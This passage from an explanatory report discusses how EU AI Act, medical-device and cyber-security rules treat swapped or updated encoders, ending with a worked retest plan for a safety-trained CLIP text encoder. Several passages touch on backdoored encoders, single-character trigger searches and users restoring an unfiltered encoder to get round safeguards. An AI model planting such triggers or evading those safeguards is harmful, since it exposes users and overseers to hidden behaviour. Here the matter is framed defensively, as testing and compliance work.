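In the 2024 text of the Act, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. A provider could use this agreement to require notice before a supplier changes an encoder. But the rule exempts components that a supplier offers publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A builder who downloads a small open encoder may therefore have no right to be told about a new version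 or to get help testing it.

People who modify general-purpose models can take on duties of their own, but the threshold is high. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video, so even for the smallest such model, the modification would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

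Abdulrahman and colleagues trained their T5-XXL adapter for 42 hours on one H100 processor, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at most. That gives

42 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰

which is about 200 times too little to meet the threshold. Backdoors and safety training that use small adapters would normally fall far below it too. CLIP would not count as a general-purpose model in any case, because it generates neither language nor pictures.

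### The 2026 ban on some image generators

Ordinary image generators are not high-risk, but a newer rule could make an encoder change unlawful. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

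The ban covers generators made for this purpose. It also covers other generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The European Union's explanatory text for the amendment lists precautions such as cleaning the training data, refusal training and content filters. The list does not mention safety-trained text encoders, but it is open-ended, so such an encoder could probably count as a precaution.

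If a provider relies entirely on such an encoder and an update accidentally restores the original CLIP, the generator could fall under the ban, even though nobody intended to change its output and no conformity assessment was ever required.

The position is less clear when users restore the encoder themselves. According to the explanatory text, providers should consider foreseeable ways around their precautions that need no "significant technical modification". Replacing one public file with another takes little skill, but it puts a different model into the system. If regulators consider this a minor change, the provider of a downloadable generator could not safely rely on its encoder alone as a precaution.

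The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. The component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A vision system that stops a robot arm when someone comes close would qualify, while one that only helps the arm work faster would not. The same encoder could therefore need a strict assessment in one robot but not in another.

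### How medical-device rules handle changes

Medical device regulators have more experience with software updates. Schnurr points to EU guidance that gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. He suggests that the Commission could produce similar lists for AI. A list for encoders might class a new model or a different output layer as significant, and moving an identical file to a new location as non-significant.

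In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release them, and their risks. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

A plan for software that looks for tumours in scans might allow new versions of its vision encoder as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. The main advantage is that the maker chooses the test before seeing the results. If the new encoder fails, the maker can't switch to an easier test and still claim to have followed the plan.

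An approved plan for updating one device may not protect other devices that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where software estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate when advising on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The estimates no longer mean what they did when the other two systems were tested, so the alarms may become less reliable. This can happen without any of the systems undergoing a substantial modification.

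An encoder can cause the same problem inside a single product. The AI Act handles that case better because its test applies to the whole system. A provider who replaces an encoder has to consider whether the complete system still complies, including parts that nobody edited. When the components belong to separate companies, as in the hospital, it is much less clear who has to check the combination.

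Schnurr also discusses draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, an update may count as substantial if it creates a new route for attacks or makes a known one more likely to succeed. An update that installs an encoder from an unverified account could qualify, even if the product's ordinary outputs stayed the same.

### A retest plan for a new text encoder

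As an example, version 3.3 of the invented image generator PictureMaker replaces its CLIP-L text encoder with another copy that Example Studio has trained to suppress violence. The other two text encoders, the denoiser, the image decoder and the image filter stay the same. The filter has its own image encoder, and separate software adds an invisible watermark to each finished picture.

The studio made five safety claims for version 3.2. The table lists the evidence for each claim, the part that remains valid for version 3.3, and the smallest reasonable retest.

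| Safety claim | Evidence from version 3.2 | Still valid | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of prompts for violence produce a violent picture before filtering | Results from 1,000 such prompts | None | 300 prompts with the filter off; at most 8 violent pictures |
| At most 1% of those prompts deliver a violent picture to the user | The generator's results, combined with a test of the filter on labelled pictures | The filter's results on the labelled pictures | Filter the 300 new pictures; no violent one may get through |
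| Harmless prompts on related subjects, such as surgery, still work | Questions about pictures from 240 prompts | The old pictures, as a baseline | Repeat the 240 prompts with the same starting noise |
| No single added character changes the subject of a picture | A search of about 160,000 characters in each encoder | Results for the two unchanged encoders | Search the new CLIP-L |
| Every picture carries a detectable watermark | A detector's results on 1,000 pictures | Nearly all | Run the detector on the pictures from the other tests |

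The limit of 8 violent pictures comes from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 300 prompts would produce 15 violent pictures on average and 8 or fewer less than 5% of the time. For the claim about what users receive, if 1% of prompts delivered a violent picture, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Both calculations assume that the studio picks the prompts at random from a large collection and did not use them to train the encoder. Either people or a classifier that played no part in the training should judge the pictures.

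The claim about the user also shows why a good result for one component may not hold after another is replaced. The filter has not changed, so its score on the old labelled pictures is still correct. But the new encoder might lead the denoiser to depict violence in a style that the filter recognises less well. Running the filter on the 300 new pictures checks for this and takes almost no extra work.

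For harmless prompts, the studio can use Chen and Zhu's design, with 120 prompts close to the suppressed concept, such as surgery, boxing or spilled red paint, and 120 matched prompts on neutral subjects. A vision-language model would answer about six detailed questions on each picture. The studio could require the confidence interval for the fall in correct answers to stay below 5 percentage points in both groups. The calculation should treat each picture as one unit because questions about the same picture are related.

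The search for triggers needs a trusted copy of the original CLIP-L for comparison. With five harmless prompts, it takes about 800,000 runs of the new encoder, but the studio only has to generate pictures for the characters that cause the most drift, perhaps 50. Passing this test supports only the claim about single characters. A longer trigger could still be present, so the studio should also check the new file's origin and signature.

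The whole retest needs about 590 new pictures. Generating them at five seconds each would take about 50 minutes, and judging them would take longer, but the retest is still small enough to repeat for every new encoder.

A larger change would need more testing. If the studio replaced CLIP-L with a language model and trained a new denoiser to match, only the evidence about the watermark and the filter's old labelled pictures would clearly still apply. If the tokenizer changed, the studio would need to test long prompts, because the new tokenizer might cut off the endings. If PictureMaker also had a prompt filter that used CLIP-L's vectors, the studio would have to reset and retest that filter's threshold before running the other tests.

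The studio should write down the pass marks before it sees any results and keep to them. An encoder with a true rate of 5% has about a 3.4% chance of passing the first test on a single attempt. If the studio reran the test with new prompts after each failure, the chance of passing within three attempts would be about 10%.
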